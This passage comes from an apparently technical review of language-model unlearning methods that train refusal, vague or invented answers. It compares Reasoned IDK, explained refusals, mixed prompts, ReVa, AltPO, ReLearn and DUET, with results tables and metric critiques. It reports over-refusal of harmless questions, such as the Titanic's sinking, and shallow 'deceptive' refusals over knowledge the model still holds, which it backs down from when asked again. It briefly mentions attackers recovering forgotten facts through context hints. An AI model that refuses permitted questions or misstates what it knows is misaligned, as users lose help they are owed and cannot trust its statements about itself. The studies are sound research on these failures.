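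The paper's own method trains the model on coherent reasoning traces that reveal nothing and end in a refusal. One experiment varied which part of that target counted in the loss. When only the answer counted, reasoning forgetting was 0.14 and the response score was 0.23. When only the trace counted, answer forgetting was 0.36 and the response score was 0.31. (These labels follow the paper's text; its table reverses them.) The full method trains on both parts, weighting them equally regardless of trace length, and scored 0.84 for answer forgetting, 0.62 for reasoning forgetting and 0.85 for the response. It also includes another training stage, so not all of the gain comes from covering both parts.

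### Reasoning on questions the model should answer

Yoon and colleagues present Reasoned IDK as a way to preserve coherent reasoning, but they don't measure the length or coherence of traces on retained questions. Utility is measured only on final answers, so a model could shrink its reasoning to a single line without losing utility if its answers stayed the same. Direct IDK, which trains one-line traces, seems the most likely to cause this, although the retain loss includes full traces. Comparing trace lengths on the retain set before and after unlearning would show whether this happens, without any new training.

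Reasoning tests give indirect evidence. Yan and colleagues found that after refusal training on 10 authors, accuracy fell from 55% to 47% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and from 37% to 31% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy rose from 52% to 56% on BBH, a mixed set of reasoning tasks. The average loss across the three tests was about 3 points. Some of the lost accuracy may come from refusals.

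In a second experiment, on harmful requests, refusal training halved the BBH score to 26%. Three gradient-ascent methods scored lower still, between 21% and 23%, so the refusals are probably not the main cause of the drop. The retain set was SQuAD, a collection of reading questions with short answers, which may do little to protect longer reasoning.

### Training on an explanation of the refusal

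Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, propose a target that explains why the model does not answer. Reasoned IDK imitates ignorance, whereas these traces treat the subject as off limits. For each item in the forget set, a DeepSeek reasoning model writes a trace that identifies the question as part of the forbidden subject, then a refusal that offers to discuss something else. The complete loss is:

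$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(c \mid x;\theta)+\log p(a \mid x,c;\theta)\big]+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GradDiff}}$$

The first part trains the model to produce the new trace $c$ and refusal $a$. The second part is GradDiff (gradient ascent with a retain loss), with $\alpha=0.1$. The researchers started from Llama and Zephyr chat or base models, not reasoning models, and added markers for the reasoning and the answer to the models' vocabulary.

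They compared the method with seven others, including gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO and a plain "I don't know" target with a retain loss. The baselines used default settings from a shared software package. A DeepSeek model rated the responses from 0 to 10. On TOFU, the retention scores come from questions about world facts:

| Target | Authors to forget | Readability | Specificity | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
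| Original model | none | 7.27 | 8.61 | 8.51 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | 5.18 | 6.91 | 7.55 |
| "I don't know" | 10 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| "I don't know" | 20 | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.09 |
| Explained refusal | 2 | 7.12 | 4.23 | 5.07 |
| Explained refusal | 10 | 6.60 | 3.68 | 4.41 |
| Explained refusal | 20 | 8.35 | 1.17 | 2.60 |

As in the original TOFU experiments, the plain target failed between 2 and 10 authors, but here the refusals also looped. Asked which city is famous for the Boston Tea Party, the model kept repeating "I'm not informed on that subject". Explained refusals stayed readable, but with 20 authors they rarely answered the question, and their specificity fell to 1.17, slightly below the plain target's 1.21.

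The unlearning scores on TOFU are less reassuring than they look. Liao and colleagues calculate them on the questions about real authors, which TOFU includes to check that a model still answers them. One of their examples of successful unlearning is a refusal to say which actress Arthur Miller married, which counts as over-refusal under TOFU's original rules. A third of the unlearning score is also for offering helpful alternatives, which the DeepSeek prompt called for and "I don't know" cannot provide.

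Results for general ability were mixed on the other benchmarks. On WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, explained refusals left MMLU accuracy at 45.8% after biology unlearning and 44.0% after cybersecurity unlearning. The plain refusal target left it at 31.9% and 27.6%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. RMU, which scrambles the model's internal representations of the forget set, kept it at 57.1% in both cases. Explained refusals therefore did much less harm than the plain target, but accuracy was still at least 11 points lower than with RMU.

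After unlearning 10 authors from the TOFU dataset, the model trained on explained refusals scored 42.3% on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, compared with 47.1% for RMU and 3.9% for GradDiff. Liao and colleagues write that the plain refusal target also did well, but their table has no score for it or for the original model.

A model can also justify a refusal that makes no sense. When the researchers described the forbidden subject as "personal information" instead of "author profile", the model refused to say what year the first iPhone came out, on the grounds that a product's release is personal information. It gave a similar reason for refusing to say when the Titanic sank. Specificity on world facts fell from 4.23 to 2.31.

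### Separating the target from the loss

Comparing explained refusals with the plain target can't show which part of the method helped, because the plain version also lacks gradient ascent. Liao and colleagues test this by removing parts of their method one at a time. The scores below are averages of the three unlearning ratings and the three retention ratings.

| Version | Unlearning, WMDP biology | Retention, WMDP biology | Unlearning, TOFU 10 authors | Retention, TOFU 10 authors |
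|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 7.01 | 4.19 | 7.00 | 4.90 |
| Refusals without traces | 8.99 | 2.87 | 8.97 | 2.41 |
| No GradDiff term | 3.04 | 2.99 | 4.31 | 5.32 |
| No refusal target | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

In the second row, the loss has the same form but the traces are removed. The model then refused far more often, including on harmless questions. Asked what the term *honji* means in Tendai Buddhism, it declined because of "sensitive biological information". The version trained with traces attempted an answer, though a repetitive one. This is good evidence that the traces limit over-refusal. The researchers' explanation is that the model reasons about whether a question is forbidden before it responds, but the cause may be different. The printed answer about *honji* contains no such reasoning. The traces also make the targets much longer, and the experiment doesn't control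 for length.

R-TOFU offers a weaker comparison. Its three refusal targets share one loss formula, but Answer IDK excludes the reasoning trace from the loss, and Reasoned IDK was trained for at most half as many passes as the others. R-TOFU also never tests the same refusal target with different losses.

Neither experiment therefore isolates the effect of a fixed sentence. Even without traces, Liao and colleagues used a separately written refusal for each question. Training one copy of the same model on a plain "I don't know" and another on their explained refusals, both with their GradDiff term, would compare fixed and question-specific refusals directly.

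## Several questions, supplied documents and follow-up questions

In the earlier cases, over-refusal mostly meant refusing a retain question asked on its own, such as the ones Peleg and colleagues wrote to copy the form of forget questions. Users also put two questions in one message, paste in a document and ask about it, or ask again after a refusal. Refusal training usually doesn't include prompts like these, so developers can't assume the model will respond to them as intended.

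### Two questions in one prompt

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that testing forget and retain questions separately rewards methods that merely sort prompts into two classes. When they joined a TOFU question about an author to forget with one about an author to keep, many methods that did well on the usual tests performed poorly. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark built on the same idea, found that models gave much less of the retained information when the prompt also contained a forget question.

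*SEPS* (Jeung, Yoon and No, 2025) examined the effects of refusal training in this setting by applying each of ten existing unlearning methods to the Llama 2 model trained on TOFU. Five of the methods teach refusals: IDK fine-tuning and DPO, each with either the ordinary retain loss or a KL penalty, and IDK fine-tuning with answer preservation.

One of their prompts contains two questions. The first, which the model should refuse to answer, is how the occupations of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's parents influenced his writing. The second is whether Marit Hagen has won any awards. The IDK models refused the first question and stopped, and the DPO models wrote only "1.", so none of the five models answered the second.

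With the questions in the opposite order, the DPO models and the answer preservation model correctly said that Hagen had won the Nordic Literary Prize, then stopped. The two plain IDK models refused the question about Hagen and also stopped.

The models may have stopped after one answer because every training example contained one question and one answer. But a model unlearned with NPO (an untargeted method) from the same starting point, with the same retain loss, also answered the second question in the retain-first prompt. The short, complete refusals may therefore have strengthened the tendency to stop, although a single printed prompt is weak evidence.

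To measure the problem, Jeung and colleagues score each answer from 0 to 1 by averaging ROUGE, embedding similarity and a language model's rating. They average the scores of the retain questions over both orders to get $R$, do the same for the forget questions to get $F$, and define separability as:

$$\mathrm{SEPS}=\max(R-F,\,0)$$

A model that answers everything or refuses everything scores about 0, and a perfect model scores 1. A score near 0.5 can come from a model that handles the first question perfectly but never reaches the second, because it answers the retain question only when that question comes first and never reveals the forget answer.

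### Training on mixed prompts

The proposed fix changes the training data and leaves the loss alone. Each training text $s$ holds two numbered questions followed by two numbered answers, with a refusal as the answer to the forget question. The loss covers only the set $A$ of answer tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MP-IDK}}=-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A}\log p(s_t\mid s_{<t};\theta)$$

The researchers train on both orders. When the forget question comes first, the model must refuse and then continue with the sentence about Hagen's prize. JensUn++ sometimes puts a refused question before a retain question for a similar reason.

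The table compares this with two of the older methods. Its first two score columns come from questions asked alone.

| Method | Authors to forget | Utility | Forget efficacy | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDK | 2 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| IDK with answer preservation | 2 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Mixed prompts | 2 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| IDK | 10 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| IDK with answer preservation | 10 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
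| Mixed prompts | 10 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| IDK | 20 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| IDK with answer preservation | 20 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Mixed prompts | 20 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.26 |

Mixed prompts gave by far the best separability on all three tasks. With 2 authors, the score of 0.55 is barely above what a model could get by always stopping early, but in the printed samples this model dealt with both questions in either order. Answer preservation helped much less, presumably because it stops refusals from spreading to retain questions but doesn't teach the model to keep going.

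The harm to performance on single questions was slight, as Jeung and colleagues describe it, only when the model had to forget 2 authors. With 10 authors, utility was 0.23, compared with 0.66 for answer preservation, and ROUGE on single retain questions was 0.08. The judge still gave those answers 0.58 on average, so many may have been correct but very short. With 20 authors, the judge gave the answers to single forget questions 0.40, compared with 0.01 for plain IDK fine-tuning, so the model was again revealing much of what it should have forgotten.

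A likely reason for the trouble with single questions is that the new loss uses pairs and contains no prompts with only one question. The original methods had a similar problem with pairs because they trained on single questions. Training on both kinds of prompt would be a simple way to test this.

A further test used longer lists, with up to four retain and four forget questions in one prompt, on models that had unlearned two authors. Most of the older methods either answered everything or refused everything. The mixed-prompt models answered the retain questions and refused the forget questions, though they had been trained only on pairs. Each arrangement was tested on only ten prompts.

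With 2 authors to forget, untargeted methods had a separability between 0.02 and 0.04, lower than any refusal method. This was because a forget question anywhere in the prompt tended to ruin both answers, whereas a refusal leaves the first answer readable.

Dropping the question about Hagen is clearly a fault, since nobody asked for her to be forgotten. The right response is less clear when one question depends on both authors. If someone asks whether Hagen or Al-Kuwaiti is older, any useful answer reveals something about Al-Kuwaiti, so the model should probably refuse. Separability doesn't apply to such questions because they don't have a separate correct answer for each author.

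### A document that contains the answer

A user may also include the forgotten fact in the prompt. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, using TOFU and two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B. They first asked each forget-set question alone, then asked it again with the correct answer above it and an instruction to answer from that context. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether each response conveyed the right facts, and agreed with a human annotator on 97.5% of 120 responses.

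The second task is close to copying, yet many of the unlearned models couldn't do it. With 10 authors to forget, the six methods in the main experiment lowered Gemma's score by between 15.5% and 100%. That range is weak evidence about the effect of refusal targets, because only DPO used them. The table gives the share of questions Gemma answered correctly before and after the researchers added a repair to each method.

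| Method | Question alone | Question alone, repaired | With the answer supplied | With the answer supplied, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (refusals) | 0.135 | 0.190 | 0.555 | 0.855 |
| NPO | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| GradDiff | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.945 |

The DPO model answered only 111 of the 200 questions correctly with the answer in front of it. It did better than RMU and GradDiff, which produced no correct answers at all, but clearly worse than NPO and UNDIAL. (UNDIAL trains the model on altered token probabilities for the old answers.)

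The DPO model failed the other 89 questions, and in the published example it gave a stray word instead of a refusal. When asked without context for the name of an author born in Kuwait City, the model said it was unable to answer. When the researchers asked how Al-Kuwaiti brings Kuwait into his French-focused writings and supplied the answer, its whole response was "patrie", the French word for homeland. Peng and colleagues don't report how many of the failures were refusals, stray words or false statements.

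They suggest that UNDIAL performs well because it trains toward new targets and, unlike DPO, doesn't directly penalise the old answer. A model that has learned to avoid a sentence may avoid it even when it appears in a supplied document. If so, IDK fine-tuning should do better than DPO, because it has no such penalty. But it could also do worse, because its training data doesn't show the model that a question with a document attached differs from the same question alone. The experiment didn't test IDK fine-tuning, so we don't know which is the case.

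### Keeping the use of supplied facts

The repair adds a third term to the usual forget and retain losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_F\mathcal{L}_F+\lambda_R\mathcal{L}_R+\lambda_C\,C$$

$$C=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,d)}D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,d;\theta)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,d;\theta_0)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a forget-set question, $d$ is a document that answers it and $\theta_0$ is the original model. The forget loss applies to the question alone, while the new term applies to the question with its document and keeps the model's output close to the original model's. Training thus covers both situations, so the model can learn to treat them differently.

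The KL penalty here puts the unlearned model's probabilities first, so a refusal that the original model would almost never give adds a lot to the penalty. The KL penalty that did so little against over-refusal on TOFU puts the original model's probabilities first. Suppose the original model gives the correct opening word a probability of 0.9999 and a refusal's opening word 0.0001, and unlearning makes both 0.5. The penalty is about 3.9 with the unlearned model first, but only 0.69 with the original model first. A retain loss with the unlearned model first might also work better against ordinary over-refusal, although Peng and colleagues didn't test that.

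With the new term, the DPO model answered 171 of the 200 questions correctly when it had the document, up from 111. General utility rose only from 0.475 to 0.483, so the original failures weren't simply a result of broad damage to the model. The repair weakened forgetting slightly, since the model answered 38 questions correctly without any document, up from 27. DPO still had the lowest score in the table after the repair.

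Supplying the exact answer makes the test easy. The researchers also tried long, wordy paragraphs that only imply the fact, and the repaired RMU model scored 0.605 instead of 0.99. It scored 0.65 when the context contained a contradictory statement next to the true one. The researchers ran these harder tests on NPO, RMU and UNDIAL, but not on DPO.

Peng and colleagues treat the loss of this ability as a fault, and they're right about the kind of material they have in mind. Suppose a company removes a customer's records from its model, and the customer later pastes in those records and asks for a summary. The company removed the records to stop the model from giving the facts to other people. Answering from the customer's own text reveals nothing new, and "I don't know" is false when the answer is in the prompt.

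The argument is weaker for dangerous knowledge. If someone pastes in part of a weapons manual and asks for an explanation, the developers may well want a refusal, but the new term would train the model not to refuse. Peng and colleagues limit their proposal to harmless but protected content. The argument is also weaker when software fetches the document, because the user may never have seen it. Refusing in that case would protect the person who asked for removal, but deleting the document from the collection would do so more reliably.

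Some attackers recover forgotten knowledge by putting hints in the context and letting the model fill in the rest. A model that has learned to rely on a supplied document might be more vulnerable to this. The experiments don't show whether it is, because the supporting documents always contained the answer or enough information to work it out.

### Asking again after a refusal

Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, examined the honesty of refusals. They define an unlearned model as honest if it responds that it doesn't know the removed facts and keeps to that answer when asked again. They worked mainly with Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, and the biology part of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

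They asked about 1,200 questions and counted the refusals. After each refusal, they continued the conversation with the question "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" and asked for a yes or no. They counted a refusal as stable if the model said yes or refused again. The share of all questions that got a stable refusal is:

$$\mathrm{RR2R}=\mathrm{RR}\times\frac{\text{refusals upheld at the follow-up}}{\text{refusals at first}}$$

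Here RR is the refusal rate for the first question. The table shows these rates in percent, with three measures of what the model retained. Knowledge is the number of correct answers to a large set of general questions.

| Model | Refused at first | Refusal upheld | Instruction following | Knowledge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr | 1.9 | 1.5 | 99.0 | 1,591 | 58.5 |
| RMU | 1.4 | 0.2 | 98.4 | 1,597 | 57.5 |
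| RMU, then IDK | 63.4 | 26.2 | 86.8 | 1,512 | 56.8 |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9 | 45.4 | 94.6 | 1,592 | 57.6 |

RMU removes the knowledge, but the resulting model almost never responds that it does not know. IDK fine-tuning with answer preservation, applied after RMU, raised the refusal rate to 63.4%, but the model upheld only about 41% of those refusals. With ReVa, Gu and colleagues' method, the model initially refused about as often and upheld 75% of its refusals.

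The wording of the refusals makes this comparison less fair than it looks. The published examples from the IDK training data include "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism." A model that gives this refusal hasn't said that it doesn't know. If someone then asks whether it's sure that it doesn't know, "no" is a reasonable reply, but the researchers count it as backing down. ReVa is trained on expressions of ignorance, after which "yes" is the natural reply to the same question.

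A "no" also doesn't mean that the model revealed anything. The real fact, a made-up one and a bare "no" would all count against the model, although the last is mostly harmless.

In a second test, ReVa's refusal rate fell over five rounds of reworded follow-up questions, from 64.0% to 51.5%, 41.2%, 31.8% and finally 25.5%. Gu and colleagues claim only to have slowed the decline. They ran this test on ReVa alone, so we can't tell how much faster an IDK model's refusal rate would fall.

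### Refusals over intact knowledge

A stable refusal is honest only if the model has lost the knowledge. Gu and colleagues also applied IDK fine-tuning with answer preservation to an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model, without first applying RMU. Its accuracy on the WMDP multiple-choice questions barely changed, falling from 71.1% to 70.7%. It refused only 15% of the open questions and maintained about a third of those refusals.

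They call such refusals shallow and deceptive. That description fits the refusals, but the low refusal rate may have another cause. A language model wrote the training questions from biomedical texts and was told to ask about biological weapons, while many WMDP questions are about general biology that could be misused. The model trained on them may have learned to refuse a narrower subject than WMDP covers.

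Without RMU, the same training damaged Zephyr much more than the larger model. Zephyr's instruction following fell from 99.0% to 26.6%, though its MMLU score fell by only a point. The larger model's instruction following stayed at 100%. The setup therefore needs to be checked separately for each model.

### "I don't know" as an option

Refusals that a model learned in free text may not carry over to a multiple-choice question. Gu and colleagues added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know", to the WMDP questions. As a control, they replaced it with "I like the weather in California." A model that picks the fifth option because it can't answer the question should pick it less often when the option is about the weather.

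When the researchers shuffled the positions of the options, the Zephyr model trained on refusals alone chose "I don't know" 22.4% of the time and the weather option 19.6% of the time, both close to the 20% expected from random choice among the five. The original model chose them 9.9% and 3.7% of the time, so it preferred "I don't know" to the weather more clearly than the refusal-trained model did. The refusal-trained model had also become bad at following instructions, so some of its choices may have been close to random.

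ReVa didn't fix this. When the option was always listed last, the ReVa model chose it for at most about 7% of questions, even though its accuracy of 30.6% was not much better than guessing. That isn't necessarily a fault, since a student who doesn't know the answer would normally guess if wrong answers weren't penalized. But it does mean that the model still admitted ignorance mainly on open questions.

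The researchers also changed the layout of the questions, for example by labelling the options with Greek letter names. Across layouts, the rate at which the model chose "I don't know" had a standard deviation of 22.7 points for RMU followed by IDK fine-tuning and 2.2 for ReVa. A model that almost never chooses an option will also have a low standard deviation, so the gap alone doesn't show that ReVa is more consistent. The original model's standard deviation was 1.1.

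### The refusal vector

ReVa uses refusal vectors computed from a model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, and doesn't train the model to output any particular sentence. The researchers start with a model that has already been through RMU and ask it 20 questions that nobody could answer, such as how many neurons a certain private individual has, telling it that it must admit ignorance. They record the activations just before the model begins each response, then average them over the 20 questions to get a refusal vector $r$ for each layer.

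Training then moves the model's activations on forget-set texts toward that vector:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ReVa}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_F}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|h_t(x)-a\,r\big\|^2\right]$$

Here $h_t(x)$ is the activation at token $t$ of a text with $T$ tokens, and $a$ sets the vector's length. RMU uses the same formula with a random vector in place of $r$, whereas ReVa in effect trains the model to produce the activations of a model about to say that it doesn't know. A heavily weighted retain loss on Wikipedia text protects the model's other capabilities. Layer 18 of Zephyr's 32 worked best, and training took about six minutes, compared with three and a half hours for IDK fine-tuning with answer preservation.

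ReVa did little harm to retained knowledge. The model answered 1,592 of the general questions correctly, one more than the original, so it can't have started refusing many of them. IDK fine-tuning after RMU reduced the number of correct answers by 79, or about 5%. However, ReVa lowered instruction following by 4 points, and most of that drop came after the RMU step.

The method works only on knowledge that has already been removed. Applied to Zephyr without RMU, it left WMDP accuracy at about 65% and raised the refusal rate only from 1.9% to 2.4%. The model still hardly refused at all, although Gu and colleagues describe the result as superficial refusal. Perhaps the vector can make a model say it doesn't know only when it has no answer to give, or perhaps the training was too weak to override an existing answer.

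## Replacing the fixed sentence with varied or model-generated refusals

ReVa trains a model to express ignorance without giving it a fixed sentence to copy. Other methods replace the fixed target with a pool of refusals, an invented or vague answer, the behaviour of a prompted model, edits to single facts, or a reward for any response that leaves the facts out. When researchers compared these methods with a fixed refusal, the methods usually produced more readable answers about the forgotten subject. General ability improved less often, and in some experiments the fixed refusal did less harm.

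### A hundred refusals instead of one

The smallest change is to replace the fixed sentence with a pool of templates. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* uses a pool of 100. Its main experiments examine how unlearning in one language affects four others, which layers of the model change and how much knowledge is recoverable. They don't compare the pool with a single phrase, so they don't test whether it keeps the model from overfitting to one phrase. The main score checks whether a response still implies the correct answer, so it wouldn't detect looping or stilted text.

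The arithmetic of the loss suggests that variety should help only a little, because it spreads the push over more words without making it smaller. Suppose the refusals in a pool open with ten different words, each equally often. Before unlearning, all ten are improbable after a forget-set question, so training pushes each up by about 0.1 on average and pushes the old opening words down by about 1 in total. The absolute values add up to about 2, the same size as the KL gradient for a single refusal word.

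Training on varied refusals also doesn't teach the model which questions to refuse. In the TOFU experiments by Yuan and colleagues, a large pool of refusals didn't prevent over-refusal. The model's refusals were readable, but the pool may not be the reason, because those experiments differ in many other ways from the ones that used a single string.

### Plausible answers in place of refusals

Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, ran a much cleaner comparison. They give the model a forget-set question with its answer and ask it to write another answer with different facts. They do this several times per question, because a model that learns only one false answer may repeat it with confidence. Then they train with DPO:

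$$s(z)=\log p(z\mid x;\theta)-\log p(z\mid x;\theta_0),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{DPO}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y^{+})-s(y)]\big)$$

Here $y$ is the old answer, $y^{+}$ is the preferred answer, and $\theta_0$ denotes the original model's parameters. The score $s(z)$ is positive if training has made answer $z$ more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. AltPO uses an invented answer as $y^{+}$, while the baseline uses a refusal such as "I don't know". Both add the ordinary retain loss.

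Mekala and colleagues argue that a stock refusal is so unlike the model's usual answers that it forces larger changes to the parameters. The DPO loss formula supports this argument. Suppose the old answer says that Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father is a civil engineer, and the new answer uses the same wording but says he is a baker. The two answers are identical up to the word "civil", so their log-probabilities cancel there and the loss doesn't change how the model begins its answer. A refusal differs from the old answer starting at the first word, so DPO has to change how the model begins, and this change spreads to other questions.

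The table gives results for Llama 2 on TOFU, averaged over three runs. The original model's utility is 0.62. The last column is the share of forget-set responses that GPT-4o mini judged sensible and consistent with the question.

| Preferred answer | Authors to forget | Model utility | Sensible responses on the forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 2 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Invented alternatives | 2 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
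| "I don't know" | 10 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Invented alternatives | 10 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| "I don't know" | 20 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Invented alternatives | 20 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

When the model was trained to refuse questions about 10 or 20 authors, about a third of its responses were nonsense or contradicted the question. The judge doesn't seem to count refusals as failures, since refusal training scored 1.00 with 2 authors. Compared with refusal training, training on invented answers therefore improved fluency on the two larger tasks, and utility was slightly higher on all three.

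The refusal baseline did far better here than in the experiments by Yuan and colleagues. Its utility was 0.61 for 10 authors, so the model can't have refused nearly every retain question, as theirs did. Training settings evidently matter a great deal, and invented answers might have a larger advantage under harsher settings.

A second new measure also favours AltPO, but less fairly. The researchers run a gibberish detector on the forget-set responses of the unlearned model and of TOFU's reference model, then compare the scores with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. AltPO passes with a p-value of 0.92 when unlearning 20 authors, while the refusal baseline gets 0.0. But the reference model mostly makes up biographical details, so a short, clear refusal could fail just because the detector scores it differently from a sentence about an author's novels.

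### Vague answers and the probability seesaw

*ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains the model to give vague answers rather than refusals or invented facts. For a question about the email address of Isabella Marquez, a fictitious person, the target is an answer like "Fans can reach out through conventional electronic communication channels." A language model writes four kinds of variation on each question, with a vague answer to each, then checks the answers for sensitive content and rewrites any that fail. The researchers also turn some answers into sentence-completion exercises and mix in an equal amount of general questions and chatbot instructions. Training uses the ordinary loss on all this data, plus the ordinary loss and a KL penalty on the retain set.

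One explanation for the incoherence of gradient ascent and NPO is a "probability seesaw". For example, a model completing a sentence about where Bilbo Baggins lives gives "Hobbiton" a probability of 0.99. If training only lowers that probability, the difference may shift to a fragment such as "Hobbit", and the model then continues the sentence from that fragment. Training on a new answer, by contrast, raises the probability of a chosen continuation at every position.

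This seesaw is close to the squeezing effect, and it explains the failures of methods without a target. IDK fine-tuning also raises the probability of a chosen continuation, so on this account it should produce coherent text, as it mostly did on TOFU. The seesaw doesn't explain why a model also refuses questions it should answer.

To measure fluency, Xu and colleagues define a linguistic score from three quantities: perplexity (PPL), which is low when a model finds the text predictable, and two indices of vocabulary that researchers have used to study language loss in Alzheimer's patients. For an answer of $N$ words, with $V$ distinct words of which $V_1$ occur once, these are Brunet's index and Honoré's statistic:

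$$\mathrm{BI}=N^{V^{-0.165}},\qquad \mathrm{HS}=\frac{100\log N}{1-V_1/V}$$

The score is the harmonic mean of $\sigma(-\log \mathrm{PPL})$, $\sigma(-\log \mathrm{BI})$ and $\sigma(\log \mathrm{HS})$. Because $\sigma(-\log a)=1/(1+a)$, it simplifies to:

$$\mathrm{LS}=\frac{3}{(1+\mathrm{PPL})+(1+\mathrm{BI})+(1+1/\mathrm{HS})}$$

One gradient-ascent model answered the question about the email address by repeating the word "at" 128 times. The answer has only one distinct word, so its Brunet's index is 128 and its linguistic score is 0.02, compared with the original model's average of 0.15 on the same questions. Judged by perplexity alone, which was only 1.30, the answer would look excellent.

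However, the score would be unreliable for fixed refusals. In "Sorry, I don't know", every word occurs once, so Honoré's statistic divides by zero and its term in the score approaches 1. Brunet's index is about 3. If a model had memorised this sentence with a perplexity of 1.1 and gave it as the reply to every prompt, it would appear more eloquent than the original model, with a score of 0.42, nearly three times the original's.

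On TOFU with 20 authors to forget, GPT-4o rated the fluency of ReLearn's forget-set answers at 4.76 out of 5, compared with 4.88 for the original model and 1.25 for NPO with the ordinary retain loss. ReLearn's relevance score was lower than the original model's, at 3.55 against 4.32, as expected from vague answers. On retain questions, the share of answers that kept the main facts without contradiction fell from 0.94 to 0.89.

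On a second dataset, which contains private details about fictitious people, human raters gave NPO's answers 1.18 out of 5 for fluency, but NPO's MMLU accuracy was 44.3%, less than a percentage point below the original model's 45.2%. ReLearn scored highest of the unlearned models on both MMLU and GSM8K, though its lead on MMLU can't have been large.

Xu and colleagues compare ReLearn only with gradient ascent and variants of NPO, so their experiments show that a new answer is better than no answer, but not whether a vague answer is better than a refusal. The general questions in the training mix could also account for much of the benefit, since similar data rescued Yuan and colleagues' refusal model in its last rounds.

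### Copying a model that has instructions to refuse

A developer can get a model to avoid a subject without any training by putting an instruction in front of the user's question. The effect disappears with the instruction. Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *DUET*, train the effect into the model. The teacher is the original model with an instruction to respond as if it had never known about the Harry Potter books. The student is a copy that sees only the question and learns to match the teacher's logits for the first token of the response:

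$$\mathcal{L}_{DUET}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_F\cup D_R}\Big[\sum_{i\in C_K}\ell\big(g_i(x;\theta),\,g_i(s\oplus x;\theta_0)\big)\Big]$$

Here $s\oplus x$ is the instruction $s$ followed by the question $x$, $g_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $C_K$ is the set of the teacher's $K=1{,}000$ highest-scoring tokens. $\ell$ is the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small differences and linear for large ones. The same formula applies to retain questions, where the instruction should make no difference.

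No one writes the refusals by hand. The teacher favours "Unfortunately" and "None" as openings, so the student becomes likely to start with them, and it finishes the sentence in its usual way. JensUn++ takes its refusal from the model's own replies for a similar reason.

The researchers tested this on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The first two columns give ROUGE scores, in percent, on 500 Harry Potter questions and 100 retain questions. This version of ROUGE also penalises surplus words, so looping output would lower the score.

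| Model | Harry Potter | Retain questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.0 | 84.3 | 61.5 |
| Original with the instruction (teacher) | 4.5 | 80.1 | 61.5 |
| Refusal training | 37.8 | 75.3 | 60.5 |
| Refusal training, first token only | 39.0 | 60.5 | 60.5 |
| DUET | 6.0 | 78.3 | 61.5 |

DUET did better than refusal training in every column, but the refusal baseline is suspiciously weak. A model that had learned to refuse would share few words with the correct answers, so the baseline's score of 37.8 means that it kept answering. The paper's list of training settings omits refusal training, and a higher learning rate might have made the model refuse more. DUET itself is sensitive to the learning rate. Raising it from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 7 × 10⁻⁶ lowered the retain score from 76.3 to 52.8.

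Two of the researchers' other experiments, which used the same teacher, bear more directly on fixed targets. When the student matched only the teacher's most likely token, the retain score was 63.2 and MMLU accuracy was 58.8%. Matching the 1,000 most likely tokens did less damage, with scores of 76.3 and 61.5% and almost the same degree of forgetting.

The second is an indirect test of variety. Zhong and colleagues averaged the logits of three teachers with differently styled instructions, one of which asked for a polite refusal and another for a refusal on policy grounds. The Harry Potter score rose from 4.9 to 9.8, meaning the student forgot less. The retain score rose from 78.3 to 81.0, and MMLU fell by about a point. Mixing refusal styles seems to have made the target less distinct. Averaging logits isn't quite the same as using a pool of templates, where each training example has one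 clear answer.

The teacher's instruction also determines how far refusals spread. With the instruction "Do not answer any question", the retain score fell to 50.5. A good instruction draws on the model's own understanding of what belongs to Harry Potter, which a list of training questions can't fully convey. Even so, DUET scored 55.3 at continuing passages on general subjects, compared with 65.8 for the original model and 70.4 for refusal training. Training DUET on continuations as well raised its score to 67.2.

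### Tailored refusals through model editing

Model editing changes individual facts in a model, usually to correct or update them. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use it to replace answers with refusals. They first drew the refusals at random from a pool of "I don't know" sentences. Then they had the model write a refusal for each question, using instructions and examples to get it to mention the subject without misleading the reader. The editing method stayed the same, so the comparison tests only the wording of the refusals.

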